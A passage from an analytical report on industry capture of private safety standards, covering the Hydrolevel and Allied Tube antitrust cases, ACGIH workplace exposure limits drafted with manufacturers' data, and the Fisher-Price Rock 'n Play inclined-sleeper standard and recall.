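Justice Lewis Powell, joined by Justices Byron White and William Rehnquist, made the same point in dissent and went further. ASME received between 20,000 and 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code, and one fraudulent answer had exposed it to a judgment that would destroy many nonprofit organisations. M&M, which had arranged the fraud and profited from it, had paid a tenth as much. Powell also thought that standards bodies might respond by refusing to answer questions, which would leave boiler users worse off. He read the majority's rule as making ASME liable even if a cleaner stole its stationery for a competitor. That example seems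 weak, because a cleaner has no apparent authority to interpret the code.

ASME continued to answer questions, but it began publishing all its written interpretations so that other engineers could spot mistakes, and it tightened its conflict-of-interest rules. Tara Hoke, general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers, wrote in 2011 that ASME and other bodies now emphasise consensus on interpretations as well as on standards.

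### Packing the room

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) publishes the National Electrical Code, the most influential electrical code in the United States. In the 1980s, 25 states and the District of Columbia had adopted it word for word, and 19 others had adopted it with only minor changes. Testing laboratories, insurers and electrical inspectors also relied on it. The code allowed builders to run electrical wires through steel conduit, a hollow tube that protects them inside walls and floors. Carlon, a division of Indian Head, made flexible conduit from polyvinyl chloride (PVC), a plastic, and wanted the 1981 edition to allow it.

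Carlon said its conduit was cheaper to install and less likely to short-circuit, but there was a scientific basis for worrying that it could give off poisonous fumes in a fire, especially in a tall building. The NFPA sent the proposal to a panel of specialists on which no interest could hold more than a third of the seats. The panel first rejected it, then approved it in December 1979 after Carlon supplied field demonstrations and more evidence, according to the Second Circuit's *Indian Head Inc v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation* (1987).

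The proposal still needed a majority of the members present at the NFPA's annual meeting in Boston in May 1980. The one-third cap did not apply there, and anyone who had been a member for 30 days could vote.

Allied Tube & Conduit, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, met with other steel companies early that year, and they agreed to bring as many voters as they could. They recruited 230, of whom Allied signed up 155, including sales agents, employees from two divisions that had nothing to do with electrical products, and the wife of a sales director. The Second Circuit put Allied's spending on their membership fees and expenses at over $100,000. Group leaders with walkie-talkies told the recruits when and how to vote. Few recruits had the documents needed to follow the discussion, and none spoke.

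The meeting voted 394 to 390 to send the proposal back to the panel, which kept PVC conduit out of the 1981 code. Without the 230 recruits, the motion would have lost 390 to 164, assuming they all voted with Allied and nobody else changed sides. Carlon had not recruited members of its own. Its representative had believed the rules did not allow a motion from the floor, and when he learned otherwise in April, it was too late for new members to qualify. Carlon appealed to the NFPA's board, which found the steel companies had circumvented the rules without breaking them and let the result stand.

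Indian Head sued, and Allied conceded that it had conspired to keep the plastic conduit out and had a financial interest in doing so. The jury found that Allied had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that the conduit was unsafe, but also that it had subverted the NFPA's process and unreasonably restrained trade. It put Indian Head's lost profits at $3.8 million, before tripling.

### Why the steel companies could not claim to be lobbying

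Allied's defence rested on a 1961 Supreme Court case in which railroads had run a deceptive publicity campaign to win laws that would hurt truckers. The Court held that the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, did not cover the campaign. Under this *Noerr* doctrine, named after a trucking company in the case, competitors may jointly ask the government for a law that damages their rivals, even if that is their only purpose.

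Allied argued that persuading the NFPA was the most effective way to influence state law, because so many governments copied its code. A trial judge agreed and set aside the verdict, but the Second Circuit reinstated it. The Supreme Court upheld that decision, 7–2, in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988).

Justice William Brennan accepted that Allied really was trying to influence legislation, but he did not think this was enough for immunity. If it were, companies could fix prices and claim immunity because they hoped the government would adopt those prices. Whether immunity applied depended on the context and nature of what a company did. Legislators have official authority and answer to voters, so the law presumes that they act for the public. The NFPA had no official authority, and many of its voting members had money at stake. Allied had also made the decision itself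 by bringing in its own voters, rather than just persuading others to make it.

Brennan wrote that Allied could still lobby state governments directly, or present accurate scientific evidence to the NFPA and argue for it vigorously. He admitted that the case was close.

In dissent, White, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, thought the line would be hard to find. If legislatures wrote electrical codes themselves, Allied could have testified against PVC with full immunity, and he saw no reason to treat the NFPA differently when most states adopted its code almost automatically. He also worried that a manufacturer that objected in good faith to a rival's dangerous product, and succeeded, could be sued for triple damages, with a jury deciding whether the product was safe. If manufacturers stopped taking part, the committees would lose the people who knew most about the products.

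Brennan answered that the ruling covered only interested parties who exercise decision-making power, not those who merely argue. But most standards committees let manufacturers vote, so this offers them limited reassurance.

### Whether either case was capture

Hydrolevel's case fits the definition of capture well. The public needed a cutoff that stopped the fuel in time, and a delayed cutoff mounted high enough would do that, as ASME itself confirmed in 1972. The industry's conduct is well documented. In the transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court oral argument in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982), ASME's own lawyer said that a "loaded letter got a loaded response". The text of the code never changed, but its application did for 13 months, and the definition of capture covers both. Hardin may have made an honest mistake, since he apparently agreed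 with M&M's reading over dinner, but that doesn't explain why he helped write the question he was going to answer.

Some evidence also suggests that M&M worked on code committees repeatedly, as Carpenter and Moss's definition requires. In November 1973 an M&M executive recommended keeping James on because of his skill in getting code-making bodies to "legislate" in favour of the company's products. The executive called this a planned strategy and said it had helped M&M reach a market share above 70 percent. He may have exaggerated because he was making a case for a colleague. But firms seldom put such an intention in writing, and this document became public because a competitor sued.

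The letter's role in Hydrolevel's collapse is less clear. ASME's lawyer told the Court that Hydrolevel had never succeeded commercially, and the second jury awarded a third as much as the first.

The conduit case is harder to judge because it is unclear which rule would have served the public in 1981. The NFPA allowed PVC conduit in buildings of fewer than three storeys in its 1984 code and in all buildings in 1987. If the 1984 rule was about right for the evidence then available, the 1981 code was too strict for small buildings and reasonable for tall ones. In the transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court argument in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation vs. Indian Head, Inc* (1988), Allied's lawyer said the delay had made the NFPA properly consider a safety problem it had underrated. He added that the directors were still unsure about safety when they later refused Carlon an interim approval.

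The safety explanation fits part of the outcome, and the jury accepted that Allied partly believed it. It does not fit the method, because voters who couldn't follow the discussion added nothing to anyone's knowledge of toxic fumes. The steel companies clearly captured the vote, and this probably produced a worse rule, at least for low buildings and for about three years. Both cases would be entry-barrier capture.

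In both cases the company also got its result outside the balanced committee, so the rules on balance at the drafting stage did not help Hydrolevel or Carlon. Hardin answered without his subcommittee, and Allied lost in the panel but won in a meeting that did not limit how many votes any one interest could have.

### What antitrust law can police

The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Any safety standard restrains trade to some extent, because it discourages people from making or buying products that fail it. This is also why antitrust questions come up when AI companies cooperate on safety. Courts usually weigh the harm to competition against the benefits of the standard. Brennan wrote that safety standards can help competition if experts set them on the merits and the procedures stop members with a financial interest from biasing the result. The *Hydrolevel*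 majority left open whether a good-faith interpretation with reasonable safety grounds would violate the law.

Antitrust law therefore works best against the abuses in these two cases, a misleading interpretation and a packed meeting. In each case, the victim lost money, could afford a lawyer and could recover triple its losses. Even so, Hydrolevel didn't learn the crucial fact until four years after the dinner in Chicago, too late to save the business.

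Antitrust law protects an excluded competitor less once governments adopt the standard, even though adoption may do the competitor the most harm. Indian Head's $3.8 million covered only the sales it lost because exclusion from the code damaged its product's reputation. The jury awarded nothing for the sales it lost because states and cities wrote the 1981 code into law, although Allied itself said these were most of the damage. A&O Shearman's *Sixth Circuit Applies Noerr Pennington to Private Standard Setting Organization* describes a later case in which another appeals court drew the same distinction.

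Antitrust liability may also push committees towards leniency. A manufacturer who votes to keep out a rival's dangerous product risks a lawsuit from the rival, as White's dissent pointed out, but one who votes to let it in does not. Nobody knows how often this changes a vote, but antitrust law guards against rules that are too strict and can't be expected to correct rules that are too weak.

Suppose every maker of low-water cutoffs sells a device that sticks once in 1,000 uses, and a version that sticks once in 10,000 would cost $20 more. The committee writes a test that the cheaper device passes. No manufacturer has lost a sale, so none has a reason to sue. If a company already made the better device, it could complain, but the standard wouldn't stop it from selling that device, and it would struggle to show that the low minimum had shut it out. The manufacturers might break the law if they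 agreed never to sell anything better, because antitrust law protects competition on quality. But they don't need such an agreement, because each saves $20 per device by only meeting the minimum.

A worker scalded when the cheaper device sticks cannot recover damages under antitrust law either, which compensates only for injuries to business or property. He would have to sue the manufacturer for selling a defective product, and the manufacturer could show the jury that its device had passed the industry's test.

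## Workplace chemical limits set with manufacturers' data

Workers have the most to lose when a limit on a chemical in workplace air is too lenient. They may fall ill decades later without knowing what they breathed.

In the United States, most of these limits came from the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH). Industrial hygienists measure and control workplace hazards such as dust and fumes. Despite its name, ACGIH is a private association with no formal tie to the government. Its first members were federal, state and local officials, but within a few years it also admitted academics and known industry consultants, according to Castleman and Ziem's *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (1988). ACGIH's first list, in 1942, covered 63 substances, and by 1990 it had limits for well over 500 (Galer, 1992).

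### What the number means

ACGIH calls each limit a threshold limit value, which its *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction* defines as an airborne concentration at which "nearly all workers" can be exposed day after day, over a working lifetime, without adverse health effects. Most limits are averages over an eight-hour day. If the limit for a solvent is 10 parts per million (ppm), a worker who spends two hours at 30 ppm and six hours at 2 ppm averages 9 ppm and is within the limit. Some substances also have a short-term or ceiling limit to prevent such peaks.

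"Nearly all" allows for exceptions. In the 1980s ACGIH added that a small percentage of workers might feel discomfort at the limit and a smaller percentage might become ill, but it gave no figure for either group.

A committee of unpaid volunteers set the limits. For each substance, one member wrote a short justification for a proposed limit, and the full committee then approved or changed the limit. In the mid-1980s the committee's budget was $30,000 a year, mostly for travel. A meeting could cover 20 to 30 substances, so the decisions depended heavily on the members who had written the justifications.

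The committee also depended on companies for data. Before 1971 no federal agency regulated hazards in general industry, and state agencies had few staff and little laboratory equipment. Manufacturers had measured exposures and examined their workers, but no law required them to share the results. Herbert Stokinger, the US Public Health Service toxicologist who chaired the committee, asked them for data for years. In 1969 he called the chemical industry's contribution "pathetic". In Wendy Wagner's account of information capture, companies gain influence by flooding an agency with material, but here they had influence because the committee had so little data.

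### How the 1968 list became law

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and gave it a one-time power to adopt existing federal and national consensus standards without the usual rulemaking. In 1971 OSHA used this power to turn nearly all of ACGIH's 1968 list into enforceable limits. Because OSHA copied the numbers into its own tables, the legal limits did not change when ACGIH revised its list, which is also a drawback of incorporation by reference.

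Over the next 20 years, OSHA set 12 new limits, while ACGIH lowered 234 and added 168 for substances that OSHA didn't cover, according to Rachel's Environment and Health Weekly, an advocacy newsletter. Even with close ties to industry, the ACGIH committee changed its limits much faster than the public agency did.

OSHA tried to update its exposure limits in January 1989 with a single rule for 376 substances. It used ACGIH's 1987 values for about 350 of them, according to Castleman and Ziem's *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists* (1994). The Chemical Manufacturers Association supported the rule. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal research agency that recommends exposure limits, told OSHA that 98 of ACGIH's limits were not protective enough.

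Other industry groups sued, as did the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, which thought some of the limits were too weak. In 1992 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit struck down the whole rule. It held that OSHA had to show, for each substance, that the existing limit left workers at significant risk and that the affected industries could meet the new one, but OSHA had dealt with the substances in groups. The ruling put the 1971 limits back in force, even for substances whose new limits nobody had challenged.

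In 2014 OSHA said that 95 percent of its exposure limits, which covered fewer than 500 chemicals, had not changed since 1971. Most of those old limits are numbers a private committee had settled on by 1968, and the committee has since revised many of its own limits.

### Limits drafted by the manufacturers' own staff

Barry Castleman and Grace Ziem, consultants in occupational health, searched ACGIH's published justifications for its 1986 list for limits that depended on unpublished letters, reports or telephone calls from companies. They judged that 89 limits relied on such material to an important degree and that another 15 relied on it entirely. These 104 limits made up more than a sixth of the list. They acknowledge that deciding what counted as important was a matter of judgement and that other experts would have produced a slightly different list.

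Castleman and Ziem and the New Jersey health department then tried to get the documents. Nine of the 17 companies they approached sent old material or commented on their work, while Dow Chemical sent nothing. ACGIH had no files, and Stokinger said some of the information had come only by telephone. Castleman and Ziem found copies of far less than half of the material.

For zinc stearate, a powder used in making rubber, ACGIH cited a letter in which the tyre maker B.F. Goodrich stated that many years of inhalation had caused no adverse effects. Goodrich told researchers that it had thrown the letter away and that nobody had carried out an organised study of the workers. For ethylenimine, an industrial chemical that caused cancer in animals, ACGIH relied on a Dow doctor's account of a telephone call in which a doctor at the German manufacturer BASF said that a study of 144 workers there showed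 no sign of cancer. No such study seems to have been published.

Castleman and Ziem also found minutes of the committee's meetings from the 1970s. From 1970 the committee included company scientists as "liaison" members, and it later listed them as consultants. ACGIH said they did not officially vote, but the committee had them draft limits, often for their own employers' products. In a fuller count, Castleman and Ziem found that it had assigned more than 40 Dow products to the Dow toxicologist Theodore Torkelson and 20 DuPont products to two DuPont employees.

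Hervey Elkins, a Massachusetts health official and longtime member of the committee, complained when he retired in 1975 that industry representatives often recommended limits "much above the action levels used in their own plants". His example was ethylene glycol, the main ingredient of antifreeze. The committee's limit was 100 ppm, although volunteers at rest had found that concentration intolerable within minutes or seconds. He believed an industry representative had recommended that limit.

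The 104 limits show that the committee depended on companies, but not that the limits were wrong. Some unpublished studies were sound, and a limit based on a company letter may have been better than no limit. Showing that the limits were wrong required comparing them with evidence of harm.

### What the committee's own sources reported

Roach and Rappaport, two industrial hygienists at the University of California, Berkeley, made that comparison in *But They Are Not Thresholds* (1990), using only studies the committee had cited. They started with the 1976 justifications, in which 225 of the 488 limits rested at least partly on human experience. They found 80 percent of the published studies behind those limits and dropped any in which exposure wasn't properly measured or the number of people exposed or affected was unclear. This left 158 groups of people exposed to 70 substances.

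Seventeen percent of the people exposed at or below the limit had been affected. The share was 15 percent for damage to health and 53 percent for irritation, such as sore eyes or throats. Only 11 groups had no affected members, and in eight groups everyone was affected. A smaller search of the 1986 justifications gave 14 percent.

The percentages are rough. Half the groups in the 1976 data had about ten members or fewer, and many of the effects were mild. One group of 1,182 workers exposed to the explosive tetryl made up more than two-fifths of the 1976 total and pulled the average down, because only 4 percent of them were affected. Still, many of ACGIH's own sources contradicted its statement that nearly all workers would be unaffected.

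Roach and Rappaport also reread the original articles on 28 substances with data on exposures below the limit and compared them with the committee's descriptions. For 21 of the substances, the articles reported adverse effects below the limit. ACGIH set the limit for acetaldehyde at 100 ppm to prevent excessive eye irritation, but in the study it cited, most of the volunteers had irritated eyes at 50 ppm, and several objected strenuously at 25. The limit for one mixture of PCBs, once common in electrical equipment, was 1 milligram per cubic metre of air. In the cited study, half of the 14 operators developed chloracne, a disfiguring skin disease, at a tenth of that concentration.

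Roach and Rappaport found that the limits tracked the concentrations measured in the studies rather than the health effects. The typical limit was within a factor of two of the average exposure reported. They concluded that the limits mostly reflected the exposure levels industry had already achieved.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a committee that set limits purely on health grounds would also choose numbers near the exposures people had studied. The 1986 search included only studies with data at or below the limit, which probably made the match look closer. The 21 substances are stronger evidence for the conclusion, as is Stokinger's 1968 praise of industrial experience for yielding "realistic" limits that avoided wasteful engineering.

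### ACGIH's answers and its later rules

Ernest Mastromatteo, the committee's chairman in 1988, replied to critics that the limits were based on health and that each had a published justification. Stokinger wrote that in more than 40 years there had been no case of serious health effects where exposures stayed at or below the limits. That is hard to reconcile with the change in ACGIH's limit for vinyl chloride, which fell from 500 ppm in the 1960s to 5 ppm by 1977. Another former chairman, Vernon Carter, had argued that the committee had to seek information from every source available, including industry. Roach and Rappaport agreed, but only for data on exposures and health.

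ACGIH then rewrote its justifications to cite only published literature. Castleman and Ziem objected that it had changed the references without reconsidering the limits. For 85 percent of the substances whose justifications it revised in 1991, the committee had not reviewed the limits in the previous five years. ACGIH also began asking members who suspected they had a conflict of interest to discuss it with the chairman, but it rejected an explicit ban on members developing limits for their clients' products.

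ACGIH's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2000), which the board revised in 2007, set firmer rules. Members and consultants must disclose in writing any employer, client, grant or investment that a limit could affect, and discuss their conflicts in a closed meeting at least once a year. A member with a conflict may have to stay out of a discussion, a vote or the drafting, and one who hides a relevant conflict faces dismissal. The policy would have given ACGIH grounds to stop Torkelson from drafting limits for Dow's chemicals, though it doesn't forbid such assignments outright. The disclosure forms are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the rules work.

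The committee's procedure is also more open than it was. Under ACGIH's *Threshold Limit Values for Chemical Substances Committee (TLV®-CS) Handbook* (2025), an author drafts the justification, a subcommittee reviews it, and the full committee votes on whether to publish it as an intended change. Outsiders first see the draft when it is published, and they have at least one comment period before the committee can adopt the limit. Under ACGIH's *Operations Manual* (2022), a separate committee for hazards such as noise and heat must have a majority of members from universities or government.

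### Beryllium: from 2 micrograms to 0.2

Beryllium is a light, stiff metal used in nuclear weapons, aircraft parts and copper alloys. Some people who breathe its dust become sensitised, meaning their immune system reacts to the metal. Years later, this reaction can lead to chronic beryllium disease, an incurable scarring of the lungs. Beryllium also causes lung cancer.

The Atomic Energy Commission, the government agency that ran the American nuclear weapons programme, adopted the limit of 2 micrograms of beryllium per cubic metre of air in 1949, after beryllium had killed workers and people living near the plants. Merril Eisenbud, a hygienist at the Commission, later recalled working out the number in a taxi with a physician, Willard Machle. They started from about 100 micrograms, a typical limit for heavy metals, and divided by 20 because a beryllium atom weighs about a twentieth as much.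 That gave 5, which they lowered to 2 to be safer. The calculation assumed that beryllium poisons people the way mercury does, which is wrong for a disease of the immune system. Even so, severe acute poisoning almost disappeared under the new limit.

ACGIH later adopted the same number, as did an industry consensus standard, and OSHA took its limit from that standard in 1971. In 1975 OSHA proposed 1 microgram, mainly because of evidence that beryllium caused cancer. Producers disputed the evidence and said the limit would be too expensive to meet. The Departments of Energy and Defense also objected, because the weapons programme depended on a very small number of suppliers. OSHA never finished the rule.

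Brush Wellman, the largest American beryllium producer, said for years that the limit of 2 micrograms per cubic metre of air protected workers, and attributed new cases of disease to exposures above it. In 1996 Kathleen Kreiss and colleagues reported on 136 workers at a beryllium ceramics plant where typical exposures were well below that limit. Eight were sensitised to beryllium, and several of them already had the lung disease. About one machinist in seven was sensitised, compared with roughly one in a hundred other workers.

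In 1999 the Department of Energy required extra protection at its own sites where airborne beryllium reached 0.2 micrograms per cubic meter, and ACGIH cut its limit to 0.05 in 2009. In 2012 Materion, formerly Brush Wellman, and the United Steelworkers union jointly proposed a legal limit of 0.2, which OSHA adopted in January 2017. OSHA found that a significant risk remained at that level but that most of the affected operations could not reliably meet a lower one.

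Industry influence probably helped to keep the old limit in place, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the government's own interest. A lower limit was proposed in 1975 and the producers fought it, which answers the first two questions of the capture test. The rule then stayed the same for 42 years. But two government departments also wanted to keep the old limit for military reasons, and OSHA was slow on substances that had no military use too. Materion's later support for a limit one-tenth as high shows that a manufacturer can help tighten a rule. The new limit may also have suited a company that already knew how to meet it, though there is no direct evidence of that motive.

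### Was there simply no better data?

The committee's best defence is that it used the data available. German authorities, who had based their own list on ACGIH's, reviewed the evidence behind it and found that less than 10 percent of the limits had sufficient support from animal tests and workplace experience. So ACGIH was not alone in lacking data. Without the company letters, many of the 104 substances would probably have had no limit.

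The defence fails where better evidence was available, and vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, is the clearest example. In 1961 Torkelson and his Dow colleagues published animal tests that showed effects at 100 ppm, and recommended a limit of 50. The committee proposed lowering its limit from 500 to 50 on the advice of a scientist at Esso. In early 1966 Stokinger met 50 company representatives in Pittsburgh, who told him that 50 ppm might be too low. Torkelson then suggested waiting for more experience, and the committee put off the change. The 500 ppm limit therefore stayed on the 1968 list and became law in 1971.

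The committee lowered its own limit for vinyl chloride to 200 ppm in 1971 and made Torkelson responsible for the substance. News emerged in 1974 that vinyl chloride workers had died of a rare liver cancer, and that animals had developed the same kind of tumour at 50 ppm. OSHA set a limit of 1 ppm that year. According to Castleman and Ziem, the industry met it and soon resumed growing.

Given what the committee knew in 1966, a limit of 50 ppm would have served the public better than 500, though it would not have prevented every cancer. Companies asked for a delay, and the committee granted it. The companies may have sincerely doubted the evidence, but Dow's representatives have said that it had already adopted 50 ppm for its own workers in 1961. Castleman and Ziem add that Dow knowingly exceeded that limit. Either way, Dow's toxicologist was asking the committee to wait on a number he had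 recommended in print. This is strong evidence of weakening capture for one substance.

The limits on lead additives for petrol are another example. In 1967 Robert Kehoe, the lead industry's top medical expert, privately told Stokinger that he would not expose men to the air concentration ACGIH allowed, and that no part of the industry did. He wanted ACGIH to drop the limits quietly. The committee refused and asked manufacturers for data. On 1 April 1968 a DuPont hygienist reported that workers exposed above the limits had roughly normal lead levels in their urine. The committee met over the next two days and raised both limits.

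Companies also caused some of the data shortage themselves, by holding unpublished exposure limits and test results that they could have shared. Minutes of a 1966 DuPont meeting record the importance of giving ACGIH data, particularly where the company "feels that the TLV presently is too low", meaning too strict. Sharing data selectively in this way would push limits upwards even if every figure were accurate.

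Another explanation is that the committee was weighing health against cost, which it acknowledged doing as early as 1948. A limit no factory can meet may protect nobody, so this could be reasonable policy, but it doesn't fit the claim that the limits protected nearly all workers. Vinyl chloride also shows that what an industry thinks it can achieve may be far from what it does achieve once the law requires it.

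Companies had a financial reason for wanting the limits to be seen as health thresholds. In 1935, industrialists facing lawsuits over lung disease planned a foundation to develop approved dust standards that "will act as a defense against personal injury suits". Manufacturers later used ACGIH's limits as a defense, telling juries that exposures below them had been considered safe.

The evidence doesn't show capture of the whole list. Nobody has worked out how many of the 104 limits would have differed with independent data, and minutes survive for only part of the period. Workers were probably better off with the list than without it, which would make any capture weak in Carpenter and Moss's sense. The harm grew when OSHA made the 1968 limits law and then couldn't replace them. A concession to manufacturers that the committee might have reversed in a few years could then last for decades.

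## Infant sleepers: a product standard written around the product

OSHA copied ACGIH's numbers into law once, in 1971, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household goods in the United States, has a permanent duty to defer to private standards. Congress created the CPSC in 1972 with power to write mandatory standards, as an alternative to industry self-regulation, then partly reversed itself in 1981. Under its regulations, the CPSC must now rely on a voluntary standard if the standard would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk and companies are likely to comply with it.

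A voluntary standard prevents a federal rule only if it is good enough and widely followed. If the Commission relies on one, the U.S. Code requires it to end its own rulemaking on that risk. It may end the rulemaking only after the standards body has given the standard final approval.

After recalls of millions of toys and cribs, Congress set separate rules for durable infant products. The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 orders the Commission to issue mandatory standards for them. Each must be "substantially the same as" the voluntary standard, or stricter if the Commission concludes that this would further reduce injuries. The Commission therefore starts from the private committee's text and has to justify any change to it.

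### A bed at thirty degrees

Fisher-Price, a toy maker owned by Mattel, launched the Rock 'n Play Sleeper in October 2009. It was a rocking frame with a fabric seat that held a baby on its back at a 30-degree angle, and Fisher-Price told parents their babies could sleep in it all night. American paediatricians had told parents since the 1990s to put babies to sleep on their backs. In 2005 the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended a firm crib mattress but did not mention inclines, because nobody sold an inclined sleeper.

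The House Oversight Committee's *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021) is the fullest account of the product's development. This staff report, written for the committee's chairwoman, argues a case against the company, but it draws on thousands of company documents and on interviews with Fisher-Price employees. Fisher-Price's internal safety reviewers asked three times between August 2008 and February 2009 for work on how babies would be positioned in the product. One review rated the product "unacceptable" until this was done. The company did not complete any research on whether babies could sleep safely at the product's angle.

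The company consulted one doctor, a family physician, and had parents try the product at home with 62 infants. None of the five employees interviewed could explain the choice of a 30-degree incline except by comparison with products that weren't meant for overnight sleep, such as car seats. According to a *Washington Post* investigation reprinted in the Portland Press Herald, the company didn't hire a paediatrician to evaluate the sleeper until eight years later, to defend a lawsuit.

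### From a five-degree limit to a thirty-degree limit

In April 2010 the Commission proposed a mandatory standard for bassinets, the small beds babies use for roughly their first five months. The CPSC's *Safety Standard for Bassinets and Cradles* (2010) would have limited the resting angle to 5 degrees, based on an Australian study of rocking cradles and the Australian and New Zealand standard. It also covered infant hammocks, which the Commission had linked to three deaths since 2006. The Commission expected most hammocks to fail the standard, which would in effect ban them, and asked for comments on whether this was necessary.

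The Rock 'n Play would have failed too. Fisher-Price's 2008 safety review had listed it as a "rocking hammock". The company wrote to the Commission that the rule would inadvertently ban products that did not have the risks it targeted, and that some parents reasonably wanted an incline. According to *Who Does the CPSC Protect?*, by the safety consultancy Safety Research & Strategies, the company's outside lawyers wrote its comments. Using a phrase from the Commission's own economic analysis, they argued that the sleeper served a "niche market" of parents with colicky babies. Another manufacturer, Kids II, and the industry's trade association also protested. The association had already certified the Rock 'n Play under ASTM's bassinet standard, which at the time set no limit on the incline.

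The Commission gave way and left hammocks and inclined sleepers out of its revised proposal, the CPSC's *Safety Standard for Bassinets and Cradles* (2012). Every comment on the subject had opposed including them. The Commission agreed that parents who couldn't buy these products might prop babies up in car seats or on soft bedding, which would be more dangerous. It also pointed to progress on a separate ASTM standard. ASTM did not publish that standard until May 2015, so the Commission had dropped its own limit before the replacement existed. The 1981 provisions would not have let it end a rulemaking by relying on an unfinished standard.

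Mike Steinwachs, a Fisher-Price engineer who had worked on the Rock 'n Play's hazard analysis, led the committee that wrote the new standard. The standard set a maximum seat angle of 30 degrees, the same as the Rock 'n Play's. CPSC officials told the House investigators that ASTM had no written rationale for the number. They recalled that early discussions had started from a 45-degree limit for car seats and reduced it to 30 as a safety factor.

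Dividing 45 degrees by a safety factor of 1.5 doesn't show whether 30 degrees is acceptable, because 45 degrees was not known to be safe for sleep. In 2006 a study in the *British Medical Journal* had warned that babies sleeping in car seats could have life-threatening breathing problems.

The Commission's 2012 proposal shows a much better way to set an angle. Folding mattresses can sag into a V-shaped crease, where a baby lying face down may not be able to breathe. An ASTM subcommittee worked out from the average infant's face that the nose would stay clear if each side of the crease sloped by no more than 15 degrees, and subtracted one degree for safety. The Commission objected that a limit based on the average would leave about half of babies unprotected. It used the smallest 5 percent of faces instead, which gave a crease of 158 degrees. Each side then slopes by (180 − 158) ÷ 2 = 11 degrees,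 and subtracting one gives a limit of 10. This calculation started from babies' bodies, whereas the limit for inclined sleepers started from another product. The calculation doesn't show what incline is safe for a baby lying on its back, which is a different hazard.

### How a committee can follow its rules and still approve a hazard

The House report doesn't accuse the committee of breaking ASTM's rules. Those rules cap manufacturers' employees at half of a committee, but the cap doesn't count consultants and testing laboratories that depend on manufacturers for business. Doctors and consumer advocates could take part, but ASTM didn't require doctors to.

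The committee's scope probably mattered more than its membership. The standard covered products with a sleep surface inclined at more than 10 and at most 30 degrees, according to Cristal Standards (2017). Writing it meant accepting that babies would sleep at such angles. Members could vote honestly on how strong or stable the product should be without deciding whether anyone should sell it. A paediatrician who objected to any incline would have been objecting to the committee's whole project.

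Because the Rock 'n Play was already on sale, a stricter limit would also have cost Fisher-Price money. At 30 degrees the product could stay as it was. A 20-degree limit would have forced the company to redesign a bestseller, and a 10-degree limit would have eliminated inclined sleepers altogether. Even people without bad motives could have found 30 degrees convenient. The House report doesn't describe any vote on a lower limit.

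Other manufacturers then treated the standard as evidence of safety. Dorel, which also made inclined sleepers, told the House committee that it had not consulted any physician or scientist about the design of its sleepers. It said it followed ASTM's specifications because ASTM developed them with medical and scientific input. But the ASTM committee relied for medical evidence on manufacturers that had not collected any.

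### Warnings, deaths and the recall

The warnings began well before the standard appeared. In June 2010 Australian regulators told Fisher-Price that promoting the product for sleep conflicted with accepted practice. In 2011 Health Canada said the company could sell it only as a "soother". Fisher-Price tested that label on 327 expectant mothers, found they were less interested in buying, and withdrew the product from Canada. In February 2013 an American paediatrician, Roy Benaroch, wrote to the company that using the product for routine sleep was unsafe. Fisher-Price replied that it complied with all applicable standards.

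A 15-week-old baby died in a Rock 'n Play in September 2011, and its manufacturer learned of the death in December 2012. In April 2017 the CPSC proposed making ASTM's 30-degree standard federal law. By February 2018 the CPSC had counted 17 deaths, and one of its officials wrote that the commissioners were "going to flip". In May it issued a public warning about inclined sleepers that didn't name the Rock 'n Play, because the law restricts what the CPSC can disclose about a manufacturer without the company's consent. Commissioner Eliot Kaye later told Congress that people die because of this restriction.

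In early 2019 the Commission mistakenly sent *Consumer Reports* death and injury data without removing the product names. The magazine linked at least 29 deaths to the Rock 'n Play and asked the Commission for comment on 1 April. Fisher-Price then offered to stop sales and send existing owners a new warning label, but the Commission insisted on a refund option. The company and the Commission announced the recall of about 4.7 million sleepers on 12 April. The Fisher-Price engineer stepped down as head of the ASTM subcommittee soon afterwards, according to *Consumer Reports*.

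The Rock 'n Play earned $35 million in global sales in 2017. The House report puts its death toll at more than fifty, a count of babies who died in the product, some of whom might have died in any bed. Erin Mannen, a biomechanics researcher whom the Commission paid $248,000 to study inclined sleep, found evidence of how the design could kill. Her team measured how ten infants moved and used their muscles, and found some evidence that an incline makes it easier to roll over. A baby who rolled face down on an incline had to work its abdominal muscles harder than on a flat surface and would tire sooner. Its oxygen levels also suggested a higher risk of suffocation. The final report, in September 2019, concluded that none of the inclined products tested was safe for sleep. Ten infants is a small sample, but the result agrees with what paediatricians had long advised.

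According to *Statement of Acting Chairman Robert S. Adler* (Adler, 2021), the federal rule the Commission voted for in June 2021 adopted the ASTM standard but cut the maximum angle to 10 degrees. ASTM had defined an inclined sleeper as anything above 10 degrees, so the rule excluded every product ASTM's committee had written the standard for. The rule took effect in June 2022. Congress also banned the sale of inclined sleepers outright in the Safe Sleep for Babies Act, which took effect that November. The Commission still starts from the bassinet committee's text when it regulates other infant beds. FR Tracker's *Docket No. CPSC-2010-0028* lists a revised voluntary standard put out for comment in September 2025 and a final rule that December.

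### Fisher-Price's defence

Fisher-Price denied that the product had caused any death. It told the Commission in 2018 that many of the babies who died had been sleeping with extra bedding or had rolled over, and that others had medical conditions. Some paediatricians recommended an incline for babies with reflux, although later research didn't support this. Kitty Pilarz, the company's head of product safety, told the House investigators that researchers study dangerous things and seldom publish evidence that something is safe.

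The company also hired Exponent, a consulting firm, which calculated that babies were less likely to die in a Rock 'n Play than in a crib or bassinet. Robert Kaye, the Commission's director of compliance, replied that Exponent had badly undercounted cribs, because families pass them on or sell them second-hand. If 100 babies die in cribs and an analyst counts 10 million cribs, the calculated death rate is 10 per million. If another 10 million second-hand cribs are in use, the true rate is 5 per million. Kaye also thought the comparison obscured the age group that worried the Commission most.

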